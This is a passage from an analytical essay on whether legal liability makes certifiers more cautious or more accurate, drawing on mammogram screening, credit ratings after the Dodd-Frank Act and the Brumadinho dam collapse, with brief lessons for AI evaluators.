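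Frakes and Jena (2016) found more encouraging evidence in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, which examined American hospital records after states changed the standard of care that courts use to define negligence. Quality may have improved where the law began to demand higher clinical standards. It did not measurably worsen where the law began to tolerate lower standards, or where states capped damages. If this is right, telling doctors what good care requires improves care more than raising the damages for mistakes. AI evaluators have few settled standards for courts to apply, so they could not yet benefit much from this approach.

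### Mammograms in two countries

Most doctors both examine and treat patients, but radiologists are closer to certifiers because their main product is often a report that someone else acts on. In breast cancer screening, a radiologist reads an X-ray called a mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A recall is a warning, but most recalled women do not have cancer.

Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared 5.5 million mammograms taken in the United States and Britain between 1996 and 1999. UCSF's *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003) reports that American radiologists recalled women about twice as often. Among women aged 50 to 54 at their first screening, a large American programme recalled 14.4% and the British programme 7.6%, according to Tanner's report for CBS News. American doctors also performed two to three times as many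 open surgical biopsies, in which a surgeon removes tissue for testing, but the two countries found cancer at similar rates.

Scientific American reports that the researchers thought American malpractice lawsuits might be part of the reason, but they also had other explanations. Britain's National Health Service ran nearly all screening for women of this age through one centralised programme. It gave extra scrutiny to doctors who fell below a minimum standard, and it trained mammogram readers in what they should and should not call back. American radiologists also had to continue their education, but the courses seldom covered recall or detection rates. Because the comparison covers only two countries and they differ in so many ways, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap came from liability.

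A lower warning threshold should catch more cancers as well as cause more false alarms. We can check this with figures from a later study by von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues (2015), which compared American screening with programmes in Copenhagen and on the Danish island of Funen. The last column of the table below shows the discrimination, d, that the earlier threshold model implies. The calculation treats every recall as a false alarm, which is nearly true because so few women have cancer.

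| First screening | Women recalled | Women with cancer whom screening detected | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.6% | 91.8% | 2.3 |
| Copenhagen | 4.3% | 90.5% | 3.0 |
| Funen | 3.1% | 92.5% | 3.3 |

The model implies that Copenhagen's radiologists would have caught about 98% of cancers if they had changed only their threshold, lowering it until they recalled 17.6% of women. American radiologists recalled that share but caught 92%. A more cautious threshold therefore can't explain the whole difference, and the Danish programmes seem to have been better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it. Training or the organisation of screening could explain that more easily than the fear of lawsuits.

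But the model may exaggerate this. Some cancers do not show up on a mammogram, so more cautious reading would not reveal them. Radiologists may then reach a point where further recalls produce almost nothing but false alarms. Defensive recalls beyond that point would look exactly like poor discrimination.

Recall rates can also be too low. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Fewer mammography recalls associated with higher rates of breast cancers* describes a study of British data in which fewer recalls were associated with more cancers found between screenings. Screening programmes usually set a maximum recall rate, and the researchers wanted a minimum as well. Some of the caution in American screening could be worthwhile, even if it started as protection against lawsuits.

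#### Worried radiologists and their recall rates

Comparing radiologists within one country avoids many of these problems. Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 124 American radiologists about their experience of lawsuits and examined their recall rates. About half had faced a malpractice claim, and 15% had faced one over a mammogram, according to *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary of the study. Three-quarters worried about the effect of lawsuits on mammography, and 58.5% said this concern had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended biopsies.

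However, the study found no direct association between radiologists' concern about malpractice and how often they actually recalled women, according to *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

The radiologists may have overestimated how much lawsuits affected them, and they certainly seem to have overestimated their risk of being sued. In 2002 they put their chance of facing a lawsuit in the next five years at 41%, but only 8% had reported a claim in the previous five, according to DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging*.

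Alternatively, liability may have made nearly all the radiologists more cautious. A radiologist who has never faced a lawsuit still hears about colleagues who have, and learns to read mammograms from people who worry about lawsuits. If everyone's threshold for recalling patients had fallen by the same amount, comparing worried radiologists with calmer ones would show no effect, even if liability had raised American recall rates overall. The result is evidence against the idea that individual worry drives recalls, but it can't rule out an effect on the whole profession. With 124 radiologists, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

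*Why clinicians overtest* cites a study in which pathologists who were concerned about litigation tended to need less evidence before diagnosing a tumour as malignant or indeterminate. This is some evidence that concern about liability lowers the threshold for these diagnoses, but temperament could produce the same association, since an anxious pathologist may worry more about both cancer and lawsuits.

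Some radiologists surveyed were also seriously thinking of giving up reading mammograms, which Pal (2005) asked Elmore about in *Part II* of their interview. Any who did so would be missing from later studies of recall rates, and women might wait longer for screening.

### Hedged readings

Radiologists can also hedge in their reports. *Radiology reporting* lists common phrases that make a report less certain, such as "no definite", "no obvious" and "suspicious for". It also quotes a joke about a master radiologist who suggests every known disease and signs off with "Clinical correlation required", meaning that the referring doctor should compare the image with the patient's symptoms. That advice applies to almost any scan, so it is a good example of a defensive caveat.

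McCoubrie (2026) similarly distinguishes hedging from honest uncertainty in *The rules of actionable reporting*, and advises against hedging, especially when the radiologist is fairly sure. An invented example of a calibrated caveat is "The shadow could be scarring or an early tumour, and a second scan in three months should show which."

Fear of lawsuits is only one reason for hedging. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports* also mentions real uncertainty, difficult cases and a wish to soften bad news. According to McCoubrie, vague reports have been a problem for over a century, and radiologists hedge less when the referring doctor gives them a clear question and a good medical history. An AI evaluator may likewise write a vague report if the developer withholds information, and reducing the evaluator's liability would not supply what is missing.

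McCoubrie cites evidence that hedging does not even protect radiologists from liability, and notes that many claims over poor communication arise because a radiologist failed to stress that a finding was urgent or unexpected. A vague sentence about a possible tumour might support the patient's case, because it suggests that the radiologist saw something and did not make sure that anyone acted. Auditors' disclaimers have worked better in court, in cases where banks had lost money. A judge found Grant Thornton's disclaimer reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, but that Act does not let a British business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. Disclaimers may therefore protect an AI evaluator less well if the harm is physical.

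Liability can also lead radiologists to send more alerts. McCoubrie describes a defensive radiologist who flags every abnormality, alerts several people and advises further tests and specialist discussion, just in case. Even ordinary guidance can generate many alerts. When researchers applied an American system for classifying findings, 46% of emergency reports qualified for one. Doctors who receive so many may start to ignore the urgent ones and stop reading reports that arrive without an alert. Referring doctors already fail to follow 20% to 50% of radiologists' recommendations. They are more likely to follow firm ones, so hedging may make them less likely to act on correct advice.

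### Who pays for another test

The evidence on doctors probably overstates how much more testing certifiers would do if they were liable. When an American doctor orders another scan, the patient or an insurer usually pays for it, and the doctor or hospital may earn a fee. The doctor can also use the scan in court as evidence of having taken the problem seriously. Doctors may therefore order scans that are very unlikely to find anything.

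A certifier on a fixed fee pays for extra work itself. Another month of testing an AI model adds a month of experts' salaries but no income. The fear of a lawsuit that leads a doctor to order a scan could therefore lead an evaluator to add a vague caveat instead of testing more.

Fees only partly explain doctors' behaviour. Doctors in military hospitals, who were more likely to have salaries, still gave dependants more treatment than they gave soldiers who could not sue. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, an article on Chinese court cases, cites behavioural evidence that liability leads doctors to choose more services under any payment system. But salaried doctors don't pay for the tests they order. A closer comparison for an evaluator on a fixed fee would be a doctor who paid for every test out of their salary, and none of these studies includes one.

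An evaluator that charges the developer by the day or by the test would have incentives more like an American doctor's. Liability might then make its examinations much longer, which would be useful if the extra tests improved detection. The military study gives reason to doubt that they would, since patients who could sue had many more tests but no measurably better outcomes. Paying for extra work removes an evaluator's reason to skimp, but someone still has to check that the work finds dangers a shorter examination would miss.

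## Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default, or fail to repay a debt as promised. The three big agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade bonds on a scale of about 20 steps, called notches. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade" and those rated BB+ or worse are "speculative grade". The agencies mainly claim to rank bonds by how likely they are to default. A bond rated A should be less likely to default than one rated BBB on the same date, but the agencies don't promise a particular default rate for either grade.

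Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so agencies have a reason to rate generously. In 2007 and 2008 many mortgage securities with top ratings collapsed, and Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Before the Act, agencies usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that their ratings were opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. To win a fraud suit, investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the Act, they can instead show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation of the bond. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies, and let it suspend an agency from a whole class of securities over inaccurate ratings.

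These changes took effect immediately. The SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists others that needed further rules, such as training and testing for analysts. The SEC had not finished many of those rules by April 2014. The Act also made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in offering documents, and the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings.

The new penalties made it riskier for agencies to rate a bond too high than too low. An investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may well sue, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives.

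### Lower grades and weaker reactions

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether the Act made ratings more accurate or only more cautious. They collected 26,625 new, changed and reaffirmed ratings of bonds issued by American non-financial companies from January 2006 to May 2012, and compared the ratings before and after 21 July 2010.

They measured rating levels, false warnings, and how much information downgrades gave investors. They defined a false warning as a speculative-grade rating of a bond that did not default within a year. They judged how informative a downgrade was by how far the company's bond and share prices moved when the agency announced it.

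After adjusting for companies' size, finances and share-price volatility, they found that the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability of one by about 14 percentage points for an average rating. Prices also fell less in response to downgrades after the Act, while reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. The table shows the unadjusted figures.

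| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | BB+ | BBB− |
| Ratings that were false warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average size of a downgrade | 1.41 notches | 1.17 notches |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade: mean | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade: median | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade: mean | 2.46% | 1.25% |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade: median | 0.98% | 0.38% |

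Prices fell less after a downgrade than they had before the Act, as expected if agencies had lowered their threshold for a downgrade and investors therefore learned less from each one. If the extra warnings had come from better analysis, each downgrade should have been more informative, and prices should have fallen further. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the Act led agencies to protect themselves and that investors gave the resulting downgrades less weight.

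### Problems with the inference

The first two measures overlap heavily because few companies in the sample defaulted, so nearly every speculative-grade rating counted as a false warning. The term "false" is harsh, since a BB+ rating doesn't predict default within a year. No bond defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, either before or after the Act, so better analysis could not have reduced the number of missed defaults by this measure.

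In Dimitrov and colleagues' unadjusted figures, ratings also improved after the Act and false warnings fell. Both changes disappear once the figures are adjusted for companies' condition. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because companies were recovering from a recession and deserved better ratings, but the finding then depends on how much better those ratings should have been. Between the two periods, companies' average stock-market value rose and their share prices became less volatile. In the model of rating levels, these two changes alone should have improved ratings by about three times the shortfall that the adjusted figures show after the Act. An agency that deliberately ignores stock-market swings would therefore seem to have become stricter even if its standards had stayed the same.

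*The myth of tightening credit rating standards* found that the apparent tightening in earlier research came mostly from market value and share-price volatility. After accounting for each company's risk relative to the average company's, it found little evidence that agencies had become more conservative. This relative comparison is closer to what agencies say their ratings measure.

Dimitrov and colleagues checked whether an ordinary recovery could explain their results by looking at the recession of 2001. Ratings were lower and false warnings more common after that recession too, although the stock market's response to downgrades did not change. The first two findings may therefore be partly what happens after any recession. (That recession was also followed by the Enron scandal, which put agencies under pressure of a different kind.)

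The estimated increase in false warnings depends on when the "after" period starts. With a start in July 2009, when Congress received the first version of the bill, the odds of a false warning were 1.14 times as high as before. The figure was 1.42 for a start in December 2009, when the liability provisions took shape, and 1.84 for July 2010. This pattern is consistent with rating agencies responding to the law. But markets were recovering over the same months, so a model that predicted too much improvement from that recovery could produce a similar pattern.

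The weaker price reactions are harder to dismiss, although part of the change occurred because downgrades became smaller. If bond prices fall in proportion to the number of notches in the downgrade, smaller downgrades would have reduced the average fall from 1.02% to 0.85%, which is nearly half of the actual change. The median fall in bond prices hardly changed, which suggests that the main difference was fewer very large falls. For shares, however, the median reaction also shrank, and smaller downgrades would explain only about a quarter of the drop in the mean.

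The Act may also have affected how early agencies learned bad news. An exemption had allowed companies to give rating agencies information that they withheld from the public, and the Act removed it. Agencies argued that the change would make little difference to their access, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). If it did make a difference, downgrades would have come later, after investors had already lowered the price for other reasons. Price reactions to downgrades would then have weakened even if the agencies' caution had not changed.

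### Whether ratings got better

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, examined what happened to the bonds themselves. His main sample contains 130,654 yearly observations of ratings on companies outside finance between 2004 and 2013. He separated the years before the financial crisis from the crisis and its aftermath, whereas Dimitrov and colleagues had included the crisis in their "before" period.

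His most useful test uses only the order of the ratings, not their level. It ranks bonds from the worst rating to the best and measures how early the defaults appear. The result is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen bond that defaulted had a worse rating a year earlier than a randomly chosen bond that did not. Ratings assigned at random would give 50%. The last row converts the result into d, the measure of discrimination in the threshold model.

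| | Before the crisis (2004 to June 2007) | Crisis (July 2007 to June 2009) | After the crisis (July 2009 to 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the defaulting bond had the worse rating | 78% | 93% | 92% |
| Defaulting bonds rated investment grade a year earlier | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Surviving bonds rated speculative grade | 42% | 38% | 34% |
| Implied d | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

deHaan found that ratings became much better at separating the companies that would default from the rest. Misses and false warnings both fell, and a change of threshold alone could not have reduced both. After adjusting for company and bond characteristics, deHaan still found that the odds of a false warning were about a quarter lower after the crisis than before it, which directly contradicts Dimitrov and colleagues. Comparable companies also received somewhat lower ratings in four of deHaan's six tests, so agencies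 may have become both stricter and more accurate.

The improvement may look larger than it was. deHaan counts each pair of bond and agency separately, and only 303 pairs defaulted in the first period. A few companies with many bonds could account for most of the 27% that agencies had rated investment grade. If those companies failed unexpectedly, the years before the crisis would look unusually bad, and later years would look better even if the agencies' work had not changed. But when deHaan used only new, changed and reaffirmed ratings, the chance of a correct order still rose, from 90% before the crisis to 96% after it.

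Nearly all the improvement in the main sample had appeared by June 2009, a year before the Act, so the Act's new liability can't have caused it. deHaan attributes the improvement to public criticism and pressure from regulators, and notes that in 2008 the SEC praised agencies for starting reforms before it required them. Fear of future legislation may also have contributed.

### Lost trust

deHaan found that lenders relied less on credit ratings after the crisis, whereas investors should have relied on them more if ratings had improved. In a sample of 4,022 loans, the link between a company's rating and its interest rate weakened. Loan contracts also became less likely to tie the interest rate to the rating. Lenders did not reduce their use of accounting figures in the same way, so they had not simply lost faith in public information.

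DeHaan suggests that the disastrous mortgage ratings had damaged trust in everything the agencies produced. The link between ratings and interest rates weakened less for Fitch, which had received much less of the blame, and recovered somewhat from July 2011. Distrust would also explain why prices fell less after downgrades, since investors who doubt an agency will react less to the same grade. DeHaan's earlier dissertation, *The Financial Crisis and Credibility of Corporate Credit Ratings*, found signs that the market regarded corporate ratings as too optimistic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agencies had become known for excessive caution.

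But distrust doesn't fully explain the weaker price reaction. Dimitrov and colleagues found that bond prices reacted less to downgrades after the Act only in the quarter of industries where Fitch had the smallest market share. The average fall there shrank from 1.49% to 0.40%, while elsewhere it stayed at about 0.9%. Investors who had lost faith in Moody's and S&P should have discounted their downgrades in every industry. However, the 0.40% average is based on only 148 downgrades.

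Dimitrov and colleagues chose this comparison because Moody's and S&P have more future income to protect where they face less competition. In these industries, the odds of a speculative-grade rating more than doubled and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. The comparison links caution to the value of a reputation, but the Act applied to every industry, so agencies trying to rebuild their reputations after the crisis might have behaved the same way without it.

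### Separating the law from reputation

A better test of liability compares companies whose ratings carry different risks of a lawsuit. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022), a working paper, found that after the Act, agencies waited for a company's accounts to support an upgrade for more quarters in a row before granting it. This change was concentrated in industries with a high risk of litigation, a pattern that general damage to the agencies' reputations would not easily explain.

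After the Act, agencies were less likely to reverse an upgrade, and upgraded companies were less likely to default. Downgrades changed little. The agencies seem to have set a higher standard for upgrades, which would make upgrades more reliable even if the agencies' analysis had not improved. Some companies that deserved an upgrade presumably waited longer for it.

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, found signs of better analysis after the Act, but only for simple companies, such as those with few lines of business, which are easier to analyze. They studied 1,180 rating events from 2003 to 2014 and, like deHaan, separated the crisis from the years before it. Bond prices reacted most strongly to downgrades during the crisis, which helps explain why Dimitrov and colleagues saw a decline afterwards. Compared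 with the years before the crisis, downgrades of simple companies after the Act moved bond prices by a further 0.71% to 1.11%. The reaction to downgrades of complex companies did not change significantly.

Jankowitsch and colleagues argue that agencies investigated more where information was cheap enough to collect. This matches the threshold model, in which liability produces better tests only when they cost less than they save. But the Act also told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which gave agencies another reason to make ratings informative. Ratings improved mainly for bonds that insurers and mutual funds held less of. Those investors still had to use ratings for regulatory or investment purposes, while the agencies' new liability covered all the bonds. Reducing regulators' reliance on ratings may therefore have mattered at least as much as the threat of lawsuits.

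Reputation can also encourage better work without a change in the law. *Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?* (2023) studied the adjustments analysts make to ratings using their own judgment. For companies at greater risk of default, these adjustments led to fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and agencies assigned analysts with more education and experience. The study attributes this more careful work to the agencies' wish to avoid the embarrassment of a visible failure.

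The Act may also have threatened agencies less than it seemed to in 2010. Guo, in *Credit Rating Agency Reform*, found only a handful of investor class actions against agencies in the first five years and no federal trial court decisions. Agencies had added general promises of compliance to their codes of conduct, and Guo thinks this made it harder for investors to show that an agency had failed to investigate. Agencies also faced legal danger from older ratings. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle federal and state cases over its pre-crisis ratings, and the Department of Justice said S&P had admitted facts showing that the pursuit of profit had biased those ratings.

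The Act probably made rating agencies slower to give good news where lawsuits were likely. There is weaker evidence that it led to widespread unjustified warnings or that liability improved the agencies' analysis. Even modest caution could hurt the companies they rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared a further downgrade.

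### Measuring caution on a graded scale

Researchers can measure caution in ratings without reading caveats. If an agency lowered every bond's rating by one notch, the average rating would fall, but the order of the bonds would stay the same except at the bottom of the scale. deHaan's test of order would therefore show almost no change. Better analysis would improve the order even if the average rating did not change.

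Researchers could apply the same test to AI evaluators that graded many models on a common scale. However, a few hundred cases did not settle the question even for bonds, where defaults are public.

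## Dam stability declarations in Brazil after the Brumadinho collapse

Investors lose money when a rating agency misses a default, but people can die when an engineer wrongly declares a dam stable. In January 2019, a dam near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho collapsed and killed people, four months after engineers had declared it stable. About two months after the collapse, outside auditors refused to certify the stability of 17 other dams and dikes owned by the same company.

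### How engineers judge a tailings dam

Mines crush rock to extract metal, which leaves wet waste called tailings. Companies often store tailings behind dams built largely from the same material. In the "upstream" design, the company raises the dam in steps and builds each step partly on the tailings behind the previous one. If those tailings are loose and waterlogged, they can liquefy, which means they suddenly lose their strength and flow.

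Brazilian law required mining companies to have outside engineers declare whether such dams were stable. The declaration was based on a safety factor, which is the strength that holds the dam in place divided by the forces that push it outwards. At 1.0 the two are equal and the dam is about to fail. Engineers require a margin above that because they must estimate the strength of material they mostly can't see. A minimum of 1.3, for example, means the dam's strength must exceed those forces by at least 30%.

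Engineers can calculate a dam's factor of safety in two ways. The drained calculation assumes that water can escape from the tailings when the load changes, while the undrained calculation assumes that the water stays trapped, so its pressure rises and reduces the friction between the grains. A waterlogged dam can therefore pass the drained calculation and fail the undrained one, which is more relevant to liquefaction.

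### Declaring the dam stable

The dam near Brumadinho belonged to Vale, a large Brazilian mining company. *Was the Brumadinho dam failure caused by a "normalisation of deviance"?* (Müller-Hoff, 2020) summarises the findings of an expert commission that Vale's board appointed to investigate the collapse. An auditor noticed drainage problems in 2003 and recommended a study of liquefaction in 2010. The study was not done until 2014, and it used data from 2005, which left out two later enlargements of the dam. Another study in 2016 gave poor results, and experts disagreed about the method. One method implied that the dam might fail at any moment and the other that it was stable, and the dam received its stability declaration.

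In 2017 Vale hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. Its engineers found that the safety factor was below the internationally recognised minimum, and found the same again in 2018. Internal emails, which Fox News (2019) quotes from a BBC report, show that staff were worried. In May 2018 one employee wrote that "everything points that it won't pass". An email two days later said that the results "leave us in a very vulnerable position".

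Vale was drilling long horizontal drains to lower the water level inside the dam. On 11 June, while workers were drilling the fifteenth drain, water under pressure broke out of the slope above the drill. Vale's engineers stopped the drilling, and the repair took about 60 sandbags and several days of digging, according to the state labour inspectors' report, *Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho* (Superintendência Regional do Trabalho em Minas Gerais, 2019). TÜV SÜD proposed gentler drilling, which Vale rejected, and later a set of wells. Vale had not decided how to build them when the dam collapsed.

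TÜV SÜD nevertheless declared the dam stable in June and again in September, by lowering the required minimum safety factor below the measured one. It cited a scientific article to justify this, but Vale's commission found that the article was not meant to set minimum safety factors. TÜV SÜD also attached conditions, such as a ban on explosives near the dam. A TÜV SÜD engineer and a Vale manager jointly issued the September declaration.

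The inspection report from that month openly described broken drainage pipes, drains with missing or upside-down siphons, and particles in the water that came out. These caveats were calibrated, since they would have been false of a well-kept dam. TÜV SÜD also recommended that Vale control the flow of water in the marshy ground below the dam. When labour inspectors later asked for proof that it had done so, Vale provided none. The caveats did not protect anyone because the mine's operation depended on the declaration, which was favourable.

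In November a TÜV SÜD employee wrote, "This dam has a liquefaction problem." The dam collapsed at 12:28 on 25 January 2019. The mine's offices and canteen stood below it, and the mud reached about 80 kilometres an hour. It killed 270 people, 258 of them workers. (Some counts give 272 because two of the women who died were pregnant.)

TÜV SÜD's engineers had found the danger but still declared the dam stable. In terms of the threshold model, the main problem was therefore their declaration rather than poor discrimination, and better tests would have added little. *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026), from the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), which supports relatives of the victims, describes a likely reason. Internal emails suggest that staff feared Vale would end its business with them if they refused. Vale had also given TÜV SÜD a considerably larger consulting contract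 around the time of the audit, and the commission warned that this practice could lead auditors to compromise their judgment.

Both companies reject this account. Vale denied knowing that the dam was at risk of collapse and pointed to the declarations that it was stable. TÜV SÜD has maintained that the declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time.

### Replacing inspectors who refuse

Besides TÜV SÜD, Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, had inspected the dam in March 2018. Prosecutors say Tractebel later refused to declare it safe, and that Vale then stopped using the firm for regular inspections of the dam, citing "divergences" over the criteria. They also say Vale replaced reluctant auditors on other occasions and that pressure on inspectors was a "recurrent practice", as Insurance Journal reported in March 2019. The account of Tractebel's removal relied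 on unnamed witnesses, but ECCHR describes several firms refusing to certify the dam, and Fox News reports that Vale had dropped two of them.

Tractebel and TÜV SÜD worked on the same dam under the same law, so a difference in legal liability can't easily explain why Tractebel refused to sign the stability declaration and TÜV SÜD signed it. Liability may deter most certifiers and still fail if the client can keep looking until it finds one that isn't deterred. If each firm independently had a 20% chance of clearing a particular dangerous dam, a client that could try three firms would have a 49% chance of getting the declaration. Real firms look at much the same data, so their decisions are correlated, which would lower that figure. However, a client that knows which firm is the most accommodating can go straight to it.

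A refusal would have been more useful if the regulator had learned of it and investigated. According to Jasi's *Brazil dam collapse prosecutors investigate collusion*, Brazil's National Mining Agency had 34 field inspectors for about 770 dams. Only 20 of the inspectors specialised in dams, or one for nearly 40 dams. David Chambers, a geophysicist, told Jasi that mining companies arrange their own inspections in virtually every country he knows. He knew of no firm that had recommended a step that would stop mining. He proposed that regulators choose the inspectors and mining companies pay them.

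### Thirteen dams and four dikes

Police arrested engineers within days of the collapse, and by 1 February the Federal Police had taken statements from both signatories of the September declaration. TÜV SÜD told Vale that it would stop issuing declarations until it had reviewed its methods. Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would make people who certify dams criminally liable.

Outside auditors then refused to renew the declarations for 13 of Vale's dams and four of its dikes, as Safe to Work's *Vale fails safety certification for 17 dams and dikes* reports. Vale said the auditors had reassessed the available data using "new constitutive models and more conservative resistance parameters". A constitutive model is a set of equations for how a material behaves under load, including how it loses strength. Resistance parameters are the strength values engineers put into those equations.

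These two changes could have very different effects. In an example with invented figures, two dams both had a safety factor of 1.40 under the old calculation, and the required minimum is 1.30. One dam is well drained and the other is waterlogged.

| Calculation | Well-drained dam | Waterlogged dam |
|---|---|---|
| Old calculation | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Same model, with 10% less strength assumed everywhere | 1.26 | 1.26 |
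| New model that allows for liquefaction | 1.40 | 1.00 |

Assuming less strength everywhere is equivalent to raising the required minimum. Both dams fail, and the owner cannot tell which to repair first. The new model fails only the waterlogged dam, so it better distinguishes unsafe dams from safer ones. Vale's auditors apparently made both changes, and the number of refusals alone does not show how much each contributed.

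Vale's mention of "available data" suggests that the auditors had not drilled new samples or installed new instruments. The refusals therefore look more like the result of a stricter threshold than of extra investigation. But they could still have been right. At Brumadinho, the existing data had been enough to show that the safety factor was too low, and the auditors there needed to be willing to act on it.

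There is also good reason to think that at least some of the refusals were correct. Seven of the 13 dams were inactive upstream dams that Vale said had already been evacuated under its emergency plan, so declaring them stable would have been strange. The evacuations are not fully independent evidence, though, because auditors' doubts may have prompted them. It is less clear whether the refusals for the other six dams and the four dikes were correct.

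The collapse of a dam with a current stability declaration was new technical evidence that gave engineers reason to trust similar calculations less, even if nobody could sue or prosecute them. It was also the region's second such disaster in just over three years. In November 2015, a dam at a mine that Vale owned jointly with BHP had collapsed and killed 19 people.

False alarms also did harm. A court froze 1 billion reais of Vale's money to compensate people affected by the evacuation at Vargem Grande, one of the seven dams. An unnecessary evacuation can keep families out of their homes for a long time. But a collapse can kill hundreds of people, so the argument that a low threshold can be right is much stronger for dams than for company failures.

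A dam that auditors refused to declare stable may still be standing because the refusal led Vale to drain or reinforce it, so its survival doesn't show that the refusal was a false alarm. A better test would compare samples and water-pressure readings, taken before any repairs, from the refused dams and from those whose declarations auditors renewed. Looser material and higher water pressure in the refused dams would show that the new calculations had picked out the dangerous ones. If the two groups were similar, the auditors had probably only become more cautious.

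#### Other reasons for caution

Fear of prosecution probably contributed to the refusals, but Vale had also lost much of its power to punish auditors. By early March, prosecutors had publicly accused it of replacing honest auditors, and its chief executive and other senior managers had stepped aside. Vale could hardly have dismissed another firm for being too careful. In the threshold formula, halving the loss from a false alarm has the same effect as doubling the loss from a miss, so Vale's weaker position could have made auditors more cautious even if their liability had not increased.

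ECCHR notes that Minas Gerais, the state where the dam stood, tightened its law on dams after the collapse, but the organization doubts that safety standards have fundamentally improved.

The collapse, the arrests and Vale's public disgrace all came within about nine weeks of the refusals, so their effects are very hard to separate. Engineers who inspected similar dams in countries where nobody had been arrested would be a useful comparison, because they could learn the same technical lesson from Brumadinho but had no new reason to fear prison. If they also began to refuse declarations, the technical lesson probably explains much of the refusals in Brazil.

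By January 2021, TÜV SÜD had stopped offering dam safety inspections altogether, according to Claims Journal (2021). Its withdrawal removed a firm that had given false assurance, but whose engineers had also been capable of recognising a liquefaction problem. If other competent firms had left too, dam owners would have had fewer people to find such problems.

### The cases against TÜV SÜD

In February 2020, prosecutors in Minas Gerais charged Vale, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary and 16 people. Five of the 16 worked for TÜV SÜD and faced charges that included homicide. Courts then spent years deciding which court should hear the case, and it went to the federal courts in December 2022. Hearings began on 23 February 2026, as ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) reports, and are scheduled to run until May 2027.

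In June 2026, a panel of judges at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice was due to begin considering appeals from three TÜV SÜD engineers and one Vale engineer seeking to end the criminal case against them (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*). Earlier that month, the same panel had reopened the prosecution of Vale's former chief executive.

The main civil case is in Germany, where about 1,500 relatives, survivors and affected municipalities are suing TÜV SÜD's parent company for more than €600 million. Close relatives of the dead are each seeking around €680,000. Pogust Goodhead, a law firm acting for the claimants, explains in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that the Munich court is applying Brazilian law. The claimants argue that without the stability declaration, the authorities would have evacuated people and restricted the mine.

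Unlike Barclays, which sued Grant Thornton over the audits of a hotel group, these claimants did not choose to rely on a document and had no chance to read a disclaimer or negotiate over it. TÜV SÜD mainly argues that its declarations met the legal requirements of the time. If that defence succeeded, a certifier could escape liability by following the rules even when its own staff doubted the result.

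The parent company's responsibility is a separate issue, because the Brazilian subsidiary did the work. According to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*, the court is examining what data a German engineer had and whether he could have judged from them that the dam was unstable. On 2 December 2026 it heard its first witness, a Brazilian engineer who is himself a defendant in the criminal case. He testified that colleagues had regarded the German engineer as a kind of superior (Knauth 2026, *Unfall*). The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff showed the German engineer a presentation about their doubts, and that the decision to declare the dam stable followed immediately.

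The court scheduled further witnesses for 3 and 10 December. The technical reports it ordered had not arrived by the week before the hearings, according to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). An attempt to settle failed in 2021.

Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They had not decided by 1 December 2026 whether to bring charges, and the time limit expires in January 2029, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*.

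Nearly eight years after the collapse, the Munich court has not decided whether TÜV SÜD must pay anything. Such a claim may not greatly worry a firm that discounts distant losses, or whose managers expect to leave before the court rules. The arrests came within days of the collapse and affected individual engineers. If liability influenced the auditors who refused to issue declarations in March 2019, fear of prison probably influenced them more than fear of damages.

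## Audits of online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

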